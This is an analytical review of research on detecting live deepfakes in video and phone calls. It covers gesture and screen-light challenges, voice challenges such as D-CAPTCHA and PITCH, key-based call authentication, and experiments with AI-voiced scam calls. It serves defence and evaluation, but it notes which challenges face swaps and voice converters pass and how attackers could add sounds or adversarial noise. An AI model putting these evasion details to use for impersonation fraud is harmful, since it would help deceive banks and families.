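Turning the head was the easiest challenge to fake, yet companies still use it. In July 2026 Google introduced a selfie video with guided head movements for account recovery. *Red-teaming Google's new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough* (Khambholia, 2026) reports that a tester completed the enrolment with a live deepfake. Khambholia works for Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection. The test showed that Google would accept a fake face as the reference video for an account. Enrolling a fake face is easier than matching a reference that the real owner has already recorded.

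Mittal and colleagues also built a stronger attacker by training a DeepFaceLab model on varied footage for about three weeks and adding a segmentation component for the target's face. It resisted many of the challenges, especially those that covered the face. They recommend giving such an attacker several challenges in a row. After four, scores from both people and software had risen to nearly 90%, but they compared this with the 37% cut-off from the earlier test of single challenges. A sequence might need a higher cut-off, because genuine callers also look more suspicious when they perform odd tasks.

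### The Brno experiment

By 2026 an attacker no longer needed three weeks to handle a hand in front of the face. FaceFusion, a free face-swap program, has an optional mask that keeps hands and other objects in front of the new face. Firc and colleagues at Brno University of Technology turned on this mask when they tested FaceFusion and another free program, DeepFaceLive, for their 2026 study.

Their attackers performed live. Six volunteers each recorded six sessions as themselves, six with DeepFaceLive and six with FaceFusion, for a total of 108. They impersonated 24 people in all. Each session began with two seconds of sitting still, followed by five to nine gestures in random order. The gestures included head turns, expressions, covering part of the face, and combinations such as covering the mouth while turning left. UCF, a passive detector not trained on either program, scored the video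 throughout.

The AUC was 0.878 (95% confidence interval 0.819 to 0.963) while the volunteers sat still and 0.988 (0.966 to 1.000) averaged over the gestures, a gain of 0.110 (0.032 to 0.161). It was 0.987 with only the first five gestures, and between 0.983 and 0.998 when any one volunteer was left out.

Some of the gain may come from having more video. The still segment lasted two seconds, while the gestures gave the detector at least five more stretches of video to average over, and averaging reduces noise even if the gestures don't help. Single gestures did worse than the whole series, and none of the four categories scored above 0.943. Firc and colleagues compared the two parts of the session without matching their length. To isolate the effect of the gestures, they would also have needed to record volunteers sitting still for as long as the gestures took.

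The table gives the AUC for each type of gesture. The brackets show the change from sitting still, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Gesture | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Expression | 0.871 (+0.024; −0.079 to +0.097) | 0.924 (+0.015; −0.054 to +0.094) |
| Head movement | 0.927 (+0.080; −0.013 to +0.166) | 0.943 (+0.033; −0.036 to +0.083) |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 (+0.035; −0.051 to +0.085) | 0.840 (−0.069; −0.180 to −0.017) |
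| Combination | 0.932 (+0.085; −0.002 to +0.185) | 0.867 (−0.043; −0.142 to +0.024) |

Covering the face, the best challenge in GOTCHA's automatic test, made FaceFusion harder to detect. The cause probably lies in FaceFusion's fakes, because the FaceFusion and DeepFaceLive results use the same genuine sessions and the hand didn't lower the AUC for DeepFaceLive. If the hand had made genuine faces look suspicious to the detector, it would probably have lowered both AUCs.

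The mask is an obvious candidate, but the experiment can't confirm it. The two programs differ in many other ways, and Firc and colleagues didn't repeat the FaceFusion sessions with the mask switched off. If the AUC had risen without the mask, the mask would be the likely cause, but if it had stayed at 0.840, the cause would be something else in FaceFusion or in how the detector treats its output.

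The result could also be due to chance. This was the only one of eight comparisons whose confidence interval excluded zero. If no gesture had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one interval would still exclude zero about 34% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup>). Firc and colleagues therefore call the result exploratory.

GOTCHA's scores and the Brno figures also measure different things. Most of GOTCHA's signal came from fakes in which the hand or tongue was missing. In the Brno system, software had to recognise each gesture before the session could continue, and Firc and colleagues discarded sessions that timed out. Their AUC therefore measures only how well fakes that passed this check can still be detected from the picture.

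### What six volunteers can't show

The volunteers all came from the same broad ethnic group, so the experiment can't show whether the detector works equally well on other faces. It also can't show how much the result depends on the performer's skill.

Having only six volunteers also makes the confidence intervals less reliable. Firc and colleagues calculated them by repeatedly drawing six volunteers at random from the same six, allowing repeats. Such a draw can produce only 462 different groups, and intervals based on so few people are often too narrow. The overall gain is fairly convincing because it remained when any one volunteer was removed. The evidence for the ranking of gestures is much weaker, and isn't enough to show whether head movements work better than expressions.

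The complete Brno system, which combined the detector's scores with the gesture checks, had an APCER of 2.8% (two of 72 attacks accepted) and a BPCER of 11.1% (four of 36 genuine sessions rejected). If both accepted attacks used the same program, the APCER would be 5.6% under ISO's worst-species rule. If all sessions were independent, the true BPCER could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. Sessions with the same volunteer are not independent, so the range is probably wider.

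Discarding the timed-out sessions makes both rates harder to interpret. In real use, a caller who ran out of time would fail, so counting these sessions could have raised the BPCER and lowered the APCER. Firc and colleagues did not record how many there were. Even 11.1% is more than twice the 5% that DHS allowed in its 2025 trial.

### The extra second

Attackers also took longer to respond. Firc and colleagues measured the time from the end of one gesture until the caller was holding the next one correctly. The median was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 4.0 with DeepFaceLive and 3.6 with FaceFusion. All six volunteers were slower with a face swap than in their own genuine sessions, by between 0.2 and 1.6 seconds, with a median of 1.0. If face swaps had no effect on speed, all six would be slower by chance only once in 64 times.

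The delay is a useful but weak detector, with an AUC of 0.732 per session (0.635 to 0.870) and 0.653 for single gestures (0.594 to 0.734).

The delay was most informative when the caller had to cover part of their face with a hand, with an AUC of 0.800 (0.674 to 0.961). FaceFusion's fakes were hardest to see on this challenge, so a system that measured both image quality and response time could recover some of the lost visual evidence. A bank that dropped the challenge because the images revealed less would also lose the timing evidence.

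The extra second includes the time the software takes to draw the face and pass it through the virtual camera, and any hesitation by the performer. A faster program or graphics card would shorten it. The sessions all ran on one server, so they lacked the variation that callers' own computers and connections would add. A service would have to measure its own customers' normal response times before treating a slow reply as suspicious.

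### Light from the screen

In a light challenge, the screen flashes random colours or patterns while the camera records how the user's face reflects them. The user only has to look at the screen. In liveness detection terms, this is passive for the user but still a challenge, because the system chooses a signal that the attacker can't predict.

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2019), in *Aurora Guard*, a system from the Chinese technology company Tencent, use the reflection to recover the shape of the face. For a matt surface, the brightness *F* of a point in the picture is approximately

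*F* = *ρ*(*k*<sub>room</sub> + *k*<sub>screen</sub> cos *θ*),

where *ρ* is the share of light that the surface reflects, the two *k* terms are the strength of the room light and the screen light, and *θ* is the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the screen. If the screen changes from strength *k*<sub>1</sub> to *k*<sub>2</sub>, subtracting one frame from the other gives

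(*F*<sub>1</sub> − *F*<sub>2</sub>) / (*k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub>) = *ρ* cos *θ*.

The room light cancels out, leaving a result that depends only on the material and the shape. On a real face, *θ* changes between the nose and the cheeks, while on a flat photo or tablet it is nearly the same everywhere. A later version by Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2021), also called *Aurora Guard*, estimates the material as well, which helps it detect masks. It works in light below 800 lux, which suits most rooms but not bright daylight.

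The other clue is how quickly the reflection appears. Light from the screen reaches the face almost instantly, whereas an attacker's equipment needs time to detect a new colour and produce a matching picture. *Face Flashing* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) measures this delay. A screen redraws line by line and a camera records line by line, so when the screen shows a coloured band, its reflection should appear in a predictable part of the recorded frame. A late reflection appears in the wrong part. On a screen that refreshes 60 times a second, the system can tolerate a delay of only about 1/480 of a second.

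Tang and colleagues recorded 174 people and reported 98.8% accuracy. That figure comes from the shape check on single frames, which wrongly rejected 75 of 3,000 genuine frames and accepted none of 3,000 frames filmed from screens. Accuracy fell to 97.3% outdoors at night and to 60% under severe shaking.

These systems were designed to detect fakes that an attacker holds up to a camera. Tang and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the camera or the device, which they consider reasonable for a cash machine but not for an ordinary smartphone. On a video call, the attacker controls the camera feed. The person at the other end also can't measure a delay of 1/480 of a second, because a single frame of video usually lasts much longer.

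### Reflections on a video call

In *Detecting Real-Time Deep-Fake Videos Using Active Illumination*, Gerstner and Farid (2022) adapted the idea to video calls. Their method changes the light from the caller's display in a controlled way and measures whether the face changes as expected.

In *Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing*, Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022) objected that room lighting and make-up could disturb such a subtle signal. They used the cornea instead, because it reflects like a mirror. Their method briefly shows a simple shape on the shared screen and looks for its reflection in the caller's eye. In a Zoom test with two users and two live deepfake programs, Avatarify and DeepFaceLive, the shape appeared in the real eyes, but the fake eyes showed almost no correlation with it.

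The test depended on users sitting about 30 centimetres from the screen. Guo and colleagues' formula gives a reflection about 16 pixels wide at that distance on a 720-line webcam. At 60 centimetres, a more usual distance, the reflection is only about four pixels wide, which would hardly be enough to tell a triangle from a diamond.

It would also limit their main defence against imitation. They point out that an attacker who knew the shape in advance could add it to the fake eyes, and suggest random or more complicated patterns instead. One of their examples is the date and time of the meeting, but 16 pixels leaves very little room for that.

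Reflections from the skin may be more practical on a call. *Turn Your Face Into An Attack Surface*, a study from April 2026, uses them for a different purpose, to work out from a video call what else a participant is doing on their screen. A second changing light source and filters that smooth the skin both weaken the signal, according to the study. A genuine caller with a television on nearby or a beauty filter switched on might therefore fail a light challenge. An attacker could also use a filter and have an innocent explanation for it.

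### Attempts to copy the reflection

With a live face swap, the attacker may not need to imitate the light, because the screen's flashes fall on the performer's real face and the software only has to preserve their effect. The face swapper takes some of the lighting from the performer's picture, and colour correction can match the new face to the skin around it. An avatar generated from a photo has no real face behind it, so its software would have to add the light.

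The GOTCHA experiment suggests that face swaps preserve some of the changes in lighting on a face. Participants lit their faces with a flash, and software found the same jumps in brightness in about 52% of DeepFaceLab's fakes and 83% of FSGAN's. The flash also led human judges to mistake some genuine videos for fakes. Mittal and colleagues conclude that light was the weakest type of challenge for both people and software, although head movement was weaker in their automatic scores. A single flash is a much cruder test than a random sequence of colours, so this result doesn't rule out better light challenges.

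Tang and colleagues tried to imitate the reflection by pointing a laptop at the phone that was flashing colours and having the laptop display whatever its own camera saw. The copied colours arrived clearly later than those from a mirror, so the timing check would catch this attack. Tang and colleagues concede that an attacker with an extremely fast camera and screen could succeed.

Liu and colleagues recorded five videos of faces lit by the four types of light the system uses, and replayed each one 3,000 times against new random sequences. The system accepted three of the 15,000 attempts, or 0.02%. This is strong evidence that it can reject recordings. But a fixed recording can succeed only when its colours happen to match the new sequence, so the test measured how hard the sequence was to guess. For example, if the system chose six flashes at random from four colours, a guess would be right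 once in 4,096 attempts, or about 0.024%, which is close to the measured rate.

Neither test involved software that detects the colours on the screen and changes a fake face to match. This is the most important attack for video calls, because someone who sends video directly into the call, bypassing the camera, can alter the picture itself and doesn't need a fast screen.

Recent evidence on whether such software would be convincing is indirect and mixed. Fei, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Specular Reflection Inconsistency for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection*, find that generators still struggle with shiny highlights on skin, which follow complicated physical rules. But *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) reports that passive detectors struggle particularly with genuine videos in which AI has changed the lighting. Those were finished videos, and changing the lighting during a call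 would be harder because the software would have to react to each flash as it came.

### What vendors claim

Several companies sell colour-flash checks as protection against deepfakes. VIDA's *Color Flash*, for example, analyses a sequence of colours reflected from the user's face, and the company says it detects and blocks deepfake photos and videos.

The credit agency TransUnion says in *Deepfake 深偽防範方案* (2025), a Chinese-language brochure for Hong Kong, that its combination of movement and colour checks recognises face swaps and injected video. It reports that the product passed 99.5% of 800 genuine cases and blocked more than 99% of 1,200 fakes in tests by iBeta.

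But those were Level 1 and Level 2 tests under ISO/IEC 30107-3, in which the laboratory shows its fakes to a camera. A colour check may do very well in such tests because a tablet or paper mask reflects light differently from skin. The 99% figure is weak evidence of how well the check detects injected face swaps, where the light may have fallen on a performer's real face before the software replaced it.

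## Spoken challenges and shared keys on voice calls

Gesture and light challenges do not work on a phone call because there is no face to watch. The sound also loses much of its detail in transmission. Researchers have tried asking callers for sounds that voice software handles badly. A newer approach has the caller's phone prove that it holds a secret key, so the check does not depend on how convincing the voice is.

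### What the phone line removes

A traditional phone line carries only frequencies below 4 kilohertz. That is enough to understand speech, but the traces that many speech synthesisers leave are strongest between 8 and 11 kilohertz. The detector in *SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) correctly classified 98.75% of clips in wideband recordings and 94.75% after a simulated phone line. The two sets of clips came from different speakers and synthesisers, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the phone line's effect. The detector had also trained on every synthesiser it faced, so both figures overstate how well it would do against unfamiliar ones.

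Real calls add distortion from the attacker's equipment, the handset and the network. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, a Microsoft study by Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025), 80 people acted out genuine and fraudulent calls to a call centre, using ten speech synthesisers between them. Detectors trained only on standard research recordings did much worse on these calls. Better training data, including fakes the team had sent through phone calls, improved detection more than using a larger model did.

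The team's preferred detector caught 88.2% of fakes fed straight into the phone and 76.3% of those played from a loudspeaker, at a threshold that flagged 1% of genuine speech. The loudspeaker and the room probably mask some of the synthesiser's traces, so a laboratory that tested only injected voices could overrate a detector. With video, by contrast, injection usually helps the attacker.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for a call centre. If one call in 1,000 were fake, 100,000 calls would include 100 fakes. The detector would catch about 88 of them and also flag 999 genuine callers, so only about one alarm in 12 would be right.

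Internet calls can carry higher frequencies, but the platforms process the sound in ways that detector developers can't see. *RTCFake* (2026) presents 600 hours of speech sent through popular calling platforms, so researchers can study detection under these conditions.

### D-CAPTCHA: a sound the software never learned

*Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023) turned Mirsky's proposal for challenging suspicious callers into D-CAPTCHA, a system for phone calls. It lists 28 possible tasks for the caller, including humming, whistling, yawning and knocking on something. A voice converter is trained mainly on ordinary speech. To hum convincingly in the target's voice, it would need recordings of the target humming, or enough humming from other people to infer how the target would sound.

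The system first records the caller saying their name, for comparison. It then plays a randomly chosen instruction, followed by a tone, and runs four checks on the reply.

| Check | What it measures | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Distortion in the reply | Sending the sound through a converter that can't handle it |
| Task | Whether the reply contains the requested sound | Staying silent or doing something easier |
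| Time | Whether the reply starts within about a second of the tone | Using slower software that isn't limited to live conversion |
| Identity | Whether the voice matches the one that gave the name | Switching the converter off during the task |

A reply must pass every check. Yasur and colleagues tested all the checks except the time check, using 20 volunteers and nine tasks, which included humming but not whistling. They made the fakes by running the volunteers' replies through StarGANv2-VC, the most convincing of five voice converters they had tried on listeners.

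The complete system was 91% to 100% accurate, depending on the task. It caught 89% to 100% of the fakes and rejected at most 2.3% of genuine replies. The best passive detector was 71% accurate on ordinary speech without a challenge.

The realism check contributed less to this gain than one might expect. The table gives the AUC for two of the five detectors that Yasur and colleagues tried for this check, a simple statistical model and a neural network called SpecRNet.

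| What the caller does | Statistical model | SpecRNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech, no challenge | 0.949 | 0.952 |
| Clap while talking | 0.978 | 0.538 |
| Talk over a recording | 0.970 | 0.825 |
| Vary the speed | 0.957 | 0.922 |
| Speak with emotion | 0.953 | 0.796 |
| Repeat in an accent | 0.951 | 0.914 |
| Vary the volume | 0.949 | 0.920 |
| Hum a tune | 0.949 | 0.701 |
| Sing | 0.928 | 0.834 |
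| Cough | 0.833 | 0.789 |

The statistical model improved slightly on some tasks and got worse on others, and SpecRNet got worse on all of them. Much of the system's advantage therefore probably came from the other checks, especially the task check. The same was true of GOTCHA's video challenges.

The identity check is weak on the same sounds the converter handles worst. Humming and coughing carry little of a person's identity, so an attacker could switch the converter off and hum in their own voice. If the challenge is clapping or background music, they could leave the converter running and add the sound to its output. Yasur and colleagues list both tricks.

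The identity check also compares the caller only with their own earlier recording, so someone who uses the converter from the first word will match it. The system then relies on the person answering to recognise the voice. The one-second time limit no longer excludes much either, because the converters from 2025 and 2026 described earlier add about a fifth of a second or less, leaving the attacker most of that second to start humming.

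### PITCH: twenty challenges and a listener study

In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) extended the New York University group's work on video challenges to audio. They recorded 100 people reading sentences under 20 challenges, producing 18,600 genuine clips. They then used FreeVC, a newer voice converter, to make 1.6 million fakes by converting each speaker's clips into the other speakers' voices.

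Software then scored how badly each clip had suffered:

*M* = ⅓ [(1 − *C*) + *W* + (1 − *Q*/5)].

Here *C* is 1 if the software finds the challenge in the clip and 0 if it doesn't. *W* is the share of the sentence's word information that a transcription loses, and *Q* is an automatic rating of sound quality on a five-point scale. A perfect clip would score 0. For ordinary speech, the score's AUC was only 0.56.

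| Family | Challenges, with AUC |
|---|---|
| Obstructing the voice | Cup the mouth 0.97; whisper 0.92; keep the mouth still 0.85; hold the nose 0.63 |
| Pitch, volume and speed | High pitch 0.86; softly 0.71; sing 0.70; quickly 0.67; low pitch 0.65; loudly 0.62; slowly 0.55 |
| Language | Foreign words 0.97; another accent 0.57 |
| Tone of voice | Happy or sad 0.82 |
| Noises | Cough or whistle 0.54; clap 0.51 |
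| Background sound | Instrumental music 0.98; another voice 0.90; a song with words 0.85 |

The twentieth challenge, asking a question, has no reported AUC. Mittal and colleagues kept the ten best challenges, which had an overall AUC of 0.887. That figure is somewhat inflated because they picked these ten for FreeVC's poor performance on them. But the same challenges had AUCs of 0.882 and 0.883 against two other converters, so the choice wasn't merely fitted to FreeVC.

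FreeVC often failed because it cleaned up the sound. The software's detection rate for a cupped mouth was 87 percentage points lower in fakes than in genuine clips, and its rate for instrumental music was 96 points lower. The converter had apparently kept the speech and removed everything else. Music is therefore an excellent test for catching someone who sends all their audio through the converter, but a poor one for catching someone who adds the music afterwards.

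For the listener study, Mittal and colleagues chose 6,174 clips that were hard to judge, with good sound and a close match between the fake voice and the real one. People judged these clips unaided. Another group of 91 people judged a smaller selection, saw the machine's verdict and could then change their answers. In a third analysis, the machine's verdict replaced a person's whenever the machine's confidence was higher.

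| | People alone | People shown the verdict | Machine overrules when more confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | 52.2% | 66.7% | 88.4% |
| Mean of the ten challenges | 74.6% | 80.8% | 83.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 72.6% | 79.4% | 84.5% |

The challenges clearly helped people, who did little better than chance on ordinary speech. The best challenge for them was playing a song in the background, at 90.2%. Keeping the mouth still and saying foreign words were among the worst, at just under 59%.

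The rise from 72.6% to 84.5% is less impressive as teamwork because reaching 84.5% required the machine to make 44% of the decisions, and the machine alone scored 87.7%. People who had misjudged a clip accepted the machine's correct verdict only 45% of the time, and people who had judged correctly switched to the machine's wrong verdict 30% of the time. Giving reasons for the verdict made no significant difference.

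Mittal and colleagues prefer to leave people in charge because hanging up on a genuine customer can't be undone. That is a reasonable argument, but their figures don't show that human control improves accuracy.

When the machine overrode people's judgments, accuracy was higher for ordinary speech than for responses to a challenge. This is also puzzling, because the machine's score had barely separated real from fake ordinary speech in the full collection. The selection of clips may explain the result. Either way, the listener study is better evidence that challenges help people than that they help the machine.

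Genuine callers sometimes fail the task. Human judges found that callers had performed the challenge in about 92% of genuine attempts, averaged across the ten best challenges. A bank that rejected the rest would turn away about 8% of genuine callers before checking whether they sounded fake. It could give callers a second try, since a challenge takes only about six seconds.

### How quickly the tasks aged

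Three of the challenges that FreeVC handled best (clapping, coughing and imitating an accent) had also been in D-CAPTCHA. Mittal and colleagues report that this newer converter made six of D-CAPTCHA's nine tasks ineffective. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because PITCH's score includes neither an identity check nor a detector trained on fakes, and its 20 challenges don't include humming. Still, several tasks that had looked strong against an older converter were close to useless against FreeVC by PITCH's measure.

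FreeVC came out in 2022, before Yasur and colleagues published D-CAPTCHA in January 2023. This counts against Mirsky's prediction that defenders would stay ahead. A defender may think of a new task in an afternoon, but has to test it against every new converter to know whether it works.

Mittal and colleagues are also optimistic. They assert that deepfakes will always fail to reproduce some sound, because the models don't simulate the physics of the human voice. But a model trained on enough examples may not need to simulate the physics. They attribute FreeVC's trouble with high-pitched speech to a shortage of high-pitched voices in the training data, which a developer could fix by collecting more.

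Both sets of results are now dated. The main converters are from 2021 and 2022, and PITCH didn't include commercial services such as ElevenLabs. Neither study tested a full-duplex speech model, which would have to understand the request as well as produce the sound. Mittal and colleagues excluded text-to-speech systems because those available at the time couldn't reproduce emotion and other nuances well enough to pose a serious threat.

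An attacker can also target the software that judges the reply. Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *D-CAPTCHA++*, rebuilt D-CAPTCHA and added noise to fake replies, designed to mislead its classifiers but be too faint for people to notice. Roughly a third of the altered fakes got past the deepfake detector, and a similar share got past the task check. Retraining the classifiers on such examples cut these rates to 2.3% and 0.6%. Nguyen-Le and colleagues didn't send the fakes over a phone network, which might destroy the noise, and they couldn't guarantee that the altered voice would pass the identity check.

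### CallShield: a code hidden in the voice

Both D-CAPTCHA and PITCH become less reliable as voice software improves. *CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by ignoring how the caller sounds and checking whether the caller's phone holds a secret key that the two parties agreed on before the call.

The caller's phone first sends a short start signal. The receiver's phone replies with a random challenge, and the caller's phone combines this with the key to compute a code:

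code = first 128 bits of HMAC(*K*, *N* ‖ *S*),

where *K* is the shared key, *N* is a fresh random number, *S* identifies the session and ‖ means that the two are joined together. HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The receiver's phone does the same calculation and compares the results. A recording of an earlier call is no use, because the new call has a new random number.

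The phones exchange these messages as a watermark, a very slight change to the sound of the speech. Each 40-millisecond slice of speech carries one bit, which gives 25 bits per second. A 64-bit value would therefore take

64 / 25 = 2.56 seconds.

The real exchange takes much longer. The challenge is two 64-bit values, and the code is another 128 bits. At the watermark's default strength, the receiver also misreads about 8% of bits even on a clean line, and one wrong bit would make the code invalid. CallShield therefore expands each 128-bit message to 511 bits so that it can correct up to 55 errors. An 8% error rate would produce about 41 errors per message on average.

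Each long message then takes 511 / 25, or about 20 seconds. With the start and finish signals and the markers that show where each message begins, the total is about 46 seconds. Rabhi and colleagues report 54.8 seconds when everything works the first time, because they add fixed pauses to keep the phones synchronized. Retries raise the average to about 63 seconds, and the slowest run took 106 seconds. People can talk normally during the exchange, and they need to, because the watermark is hard to read during silence.

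On clean audio, 86% of attempts succeeded the first time and 99.2% within three tries. When the system could strengthen the watermark after each failure, at least 95% succeeded under every kind of distortion tested. However, the phone channel was simulated, with noise, echo, filtering and volume changes but not the speech compression that mobile networks use.

No attacker without the key got through. The crudest synthetic voice and the best would both fail, so CallShield is useless for comparing generators.

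### A key doesn't show who is speaking

CallShield proves that the calling device has the key, but not that the person speaking owns the device, or that a person is speaking at all. A thief with the unlocked phone, a relative who had borrowed it, or an AI voice model running on it would pass. The code also depends only on the challenge and the key, so it doesn't authenticate the rest of the conversation.

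Rabhi and colleagues assume that attackers don't have the key. A phone could ask for a fingerprint or face scan before using the key, as phones do for passkeys, which would make a stolen phone less useful. The system would then depend on a biometric check again, with the error rates that FIDO measures. Because both parties hold the same key, a criminal who copied a bank's keys could also call its customers and pass as the bank.

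*Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tries to supply the missing evidence that someone is speaking. The caller's phone plays six tones at and just above 20 kilohertz, which most people can't hear, and picks up their reflections from the moving mouth, jaw and cheeks. The phone combines these movements with the speech into a watermark, which the receiver's phone checks. The method needs no shared key, but both phones must run the app.

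In tests with 22 speakers, the system separated genuine speech almost perfectly from recordings and synthetic voices with no mouth movement (AUC 1.00). When Hao and colleagues paired the fake speech with the movements of someone else saying the same sentence, the AUC fell to 0.84 for recordings and 0.88 for synthetic speech, and the system accepted 37% and 30% of these fakes, respectively.

Voice conversion is the more relevant attack for a live call, because the impersonator's own mouth forms the words. Hao and colleagues argue that it can still be detected because conversion delays the sound relative to the mouth movements, by between 36 and 179 milliseconds for the three programs they measured. That defence would weaken as converters get faster.

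Whether the watermark survives also depends on the connection. With one common internet codec, the system recognised 97% of genuine speech at 96 kilobits per second but only 8% at 48. Hao and colleagues also point out that showing a speaker is live doesn't establish who they are.

### Enrolment and strangers

A shared key is only as reliable as the identity check a bank makes before issuing it. Rabhi and colleagues suggest exchanging keys outside the call, for example when a customer registers with a bank. If registration happens online, the bank may rely on a selfie and an identity document, and a fraudster who passes that check gets a valid key. Replacing a lost phone creates the same risk, because the customer no longer has the old key and the bank has to identify them some other way.

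Keys are also awkward for large groups, because each pair of people needs its own. For *n* people that makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, or 499,500 for a company of 1,000 employees who all want to verify each other.

CallShield can't help with a caller who has never exchanged a key with the receiver, such as a new supplier or a hospital calling about a relative. It treats the call as unauthenticated, as it would a call from a fraudster. The lack of a key may not seem suspicious in a distress call, since a caller posing as a grandchild can say they have lost their phone and borrowed another.

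Mittal and colleagues think that families can often protect themselves by calling back or asking a personal question. They consider the problem much harder for call centres, which handle far more calls and in some cases, such as at insurance companies, have no system for enrolling customers. PITCH's challenges need no earlier recording or key, so a call centre could use them on a customer's first call, as long as it kept testing them against new converters.

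## Experiments with AI voices calling people

Most people who answer a scam call have no shared key and no software to score the caller's voice, so they have to judge by ear, usually while the caller is pressing them for something. Researchers have tested how well people do this, but their experiments count different things as success for the caller. Success may mean that the listener believes the voice is human, believes it belongs to a particular person, such as their sister, stays on the line long enough to hear the request, or does what the caller asks.

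None of these guarantees another. Someone can recognise that a voice is AI-generated and still give the caller a password, since many real companies use automated callers. Someone else may be convinced that their sister is calling and still refuse to send her money.

### A survey of 4,100 Americans

Banerjee and colleagues, who built the SENTRY detector, cite a study in which AI voices reached "compliance rates above 36%" in emotional scenarios. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026), the study they cite, surveyed 4,100 people chosen to represent adult internet users in the US.

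Each participant heard one recording or read one transcript, assigned at random from 37 versions, and then answered questions on five-point scales. The five scams were a MasterCard problem, a Gmail problem, a request for a donation, a police call involving a grandmother, and a call from a sister in distress. The voices came from six AI systems and, for comparison, from people. Participants knew they were taking a survey, and no one received a real call or risked any money, so their answers are predictions of what they would do.

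Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply. The highest rate was 36.1%, for the scenario in which a voice cloned with ElevenLabs played a sister in distress. The odds of compliance in that scenario were 5.33 times the odds in the MasterCard scenario, which implies a MasterCard rate of about 10%.

Banerjee and colleagues' summary leaves out that the 36% includes people who were unsure. The 36% also comes from only one of the 37 versions. If the groups were equal in size, about 111 people heard that version, and the true rate could be from about 27% to 45%.

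The story seems to have mattered at least as much as the voice. A human voice got 32.6% compliance with the donation script and 24.1% with the grandmother script. Heiding and colleagues found that the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not the listener thought the voice was AI. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because finding a caller persuasive is nearly the same judgement as saying you would comply.

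Heiding and colleagues also estimated how much such calls would earn. A scammer paying US wages to human callers would lose $27 an hour. One using Gemini, Sesame or ElevenLabs would make a profit of $1 to $3 an hour. The other three systems, including Meta's Llama Full Duplex, would lose money. Four of the paper's eight authors work at Meta. Building the system would take an engineer about 260 hours, which would cost $16,120 at $62 an hour. The ElevenLabs version would have to make calls non-stop for 226 days to recover that cost.

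That calculation assumes one call at a time. With 100 calls running at once and the same profit on each, the scammer would recover the cost in just over two days. But a profit of $1 to $3 an hour is small, and it could disappear if slightly fewer people paid.

### What 70% correct means

Participants correctly identified AI callers 70.3% of the time, which sounds like a useful skill. However, they recognised human callers only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the version. The average of the two success rates is therefore between

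(70.3% + 24.3%) / 2 ≈ 47% and (70.3% + 45.8%) / 2 ≈ 58%,

and guessing would give 50%. In the terms laboratories use for liveness detectors, these listeners had an APCER of about 30% and a BPCER of 54% to 76%. They caught most of the AI voices because they were suspicious of nearly everyone. People who often used AI did no better than those who never did.

In a much smaller experiment, listeners made the opposite mistake. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) had 22 people listen to 16 excerpts from scam calls, half of them AI-generated. They classified only 37.5% correctly, and most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human. Scoring below chance suggests that they could hear differences but drew the wrong conclusions from them. They relied on hesitations, pauses and emotional tone as signs of a human speaker, but current software can imitate all of these. Because the experiment used only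 eight AI clips, the result may reflect those clips more than AI voices in general.

People can do much better when they also see the speaker. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested 80 people in person on 30 videos each. Some videos had a fake voice, some a fake face and some both. The 31 participants with normal hearing caught 90.3% of the videos in which only the voice was fake, and mistook 11.2% of genuine videos for fakes. A mismatch between the fake voice and the real face may have helped them, and a phone call doesn't provide that clue.

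The other 49 participants were deaf, hard of hearing or users of cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly. Their results varied widely when only the voice was fake:

| Group | Participants | Fake voices caught |
|---|---|---|
| Normal hearing | 31 | 90.3% |
| Hard of hearing | 15 | 90.0% |
| Cochlear implant users | 17 | 79.4% |
| Deaf | 17 | 41.2% |

The deaf participants called genuine videos fake about as often as they called fake videos fake (41.2%), so that figure doesn't show partial success. Pasternak and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the target is deaf can neglect the voice and concentrate on the mouth movements. Captions can make fakes harder to detect because they convey the words without the sounds that might reveal them. Across all the videos, the 49 participants mistook 29.7% of genuine ones for fakes, so they also risked dismissing a real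 person.

Warning people about AI voices may only make them more suspicious. According to Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*, warned listeners were less likely to take Scottish-sounding AI voices for real people, but no better at telling AI voices from human ones. This is like setting a stricter threshold on a detector, which rejects more fakes but also more real people.

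### Voices the listener knows

All these tests are about whether a recording is genuine, which isn't enough for evaluating a scam that depends on the listener recognising a relative. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) criticise earlier studies for testing whether a voice sounded natural but not whose voice it seemed to be. For their own study, they used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of more than 200 speakers. They also warn against generalising from tests with politicians' speeches, because most listeners already know those voices well.

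Knowing a person's voice could make an imitation easier or harder to detect. A sister may notice an odd turn of phrase, but she also expects her brother to sound like himself and may not listen for faults. In Heiding and colleagues' survey, participants heard a recording of a sister in distress rather than a clone of their own sister, so the 36% doesn't show how people would respond to a familiar voice.

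*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes an experiment with seven pairs of relatives or friends, in which one person let the researchers clone their voice and the other received a scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The cloned voice and trusted number were highly persuasive together, and participants thought they would work especially well in a family emergency. The only immediate defence participants could think of was a codeword that a scammer couldn't guess.

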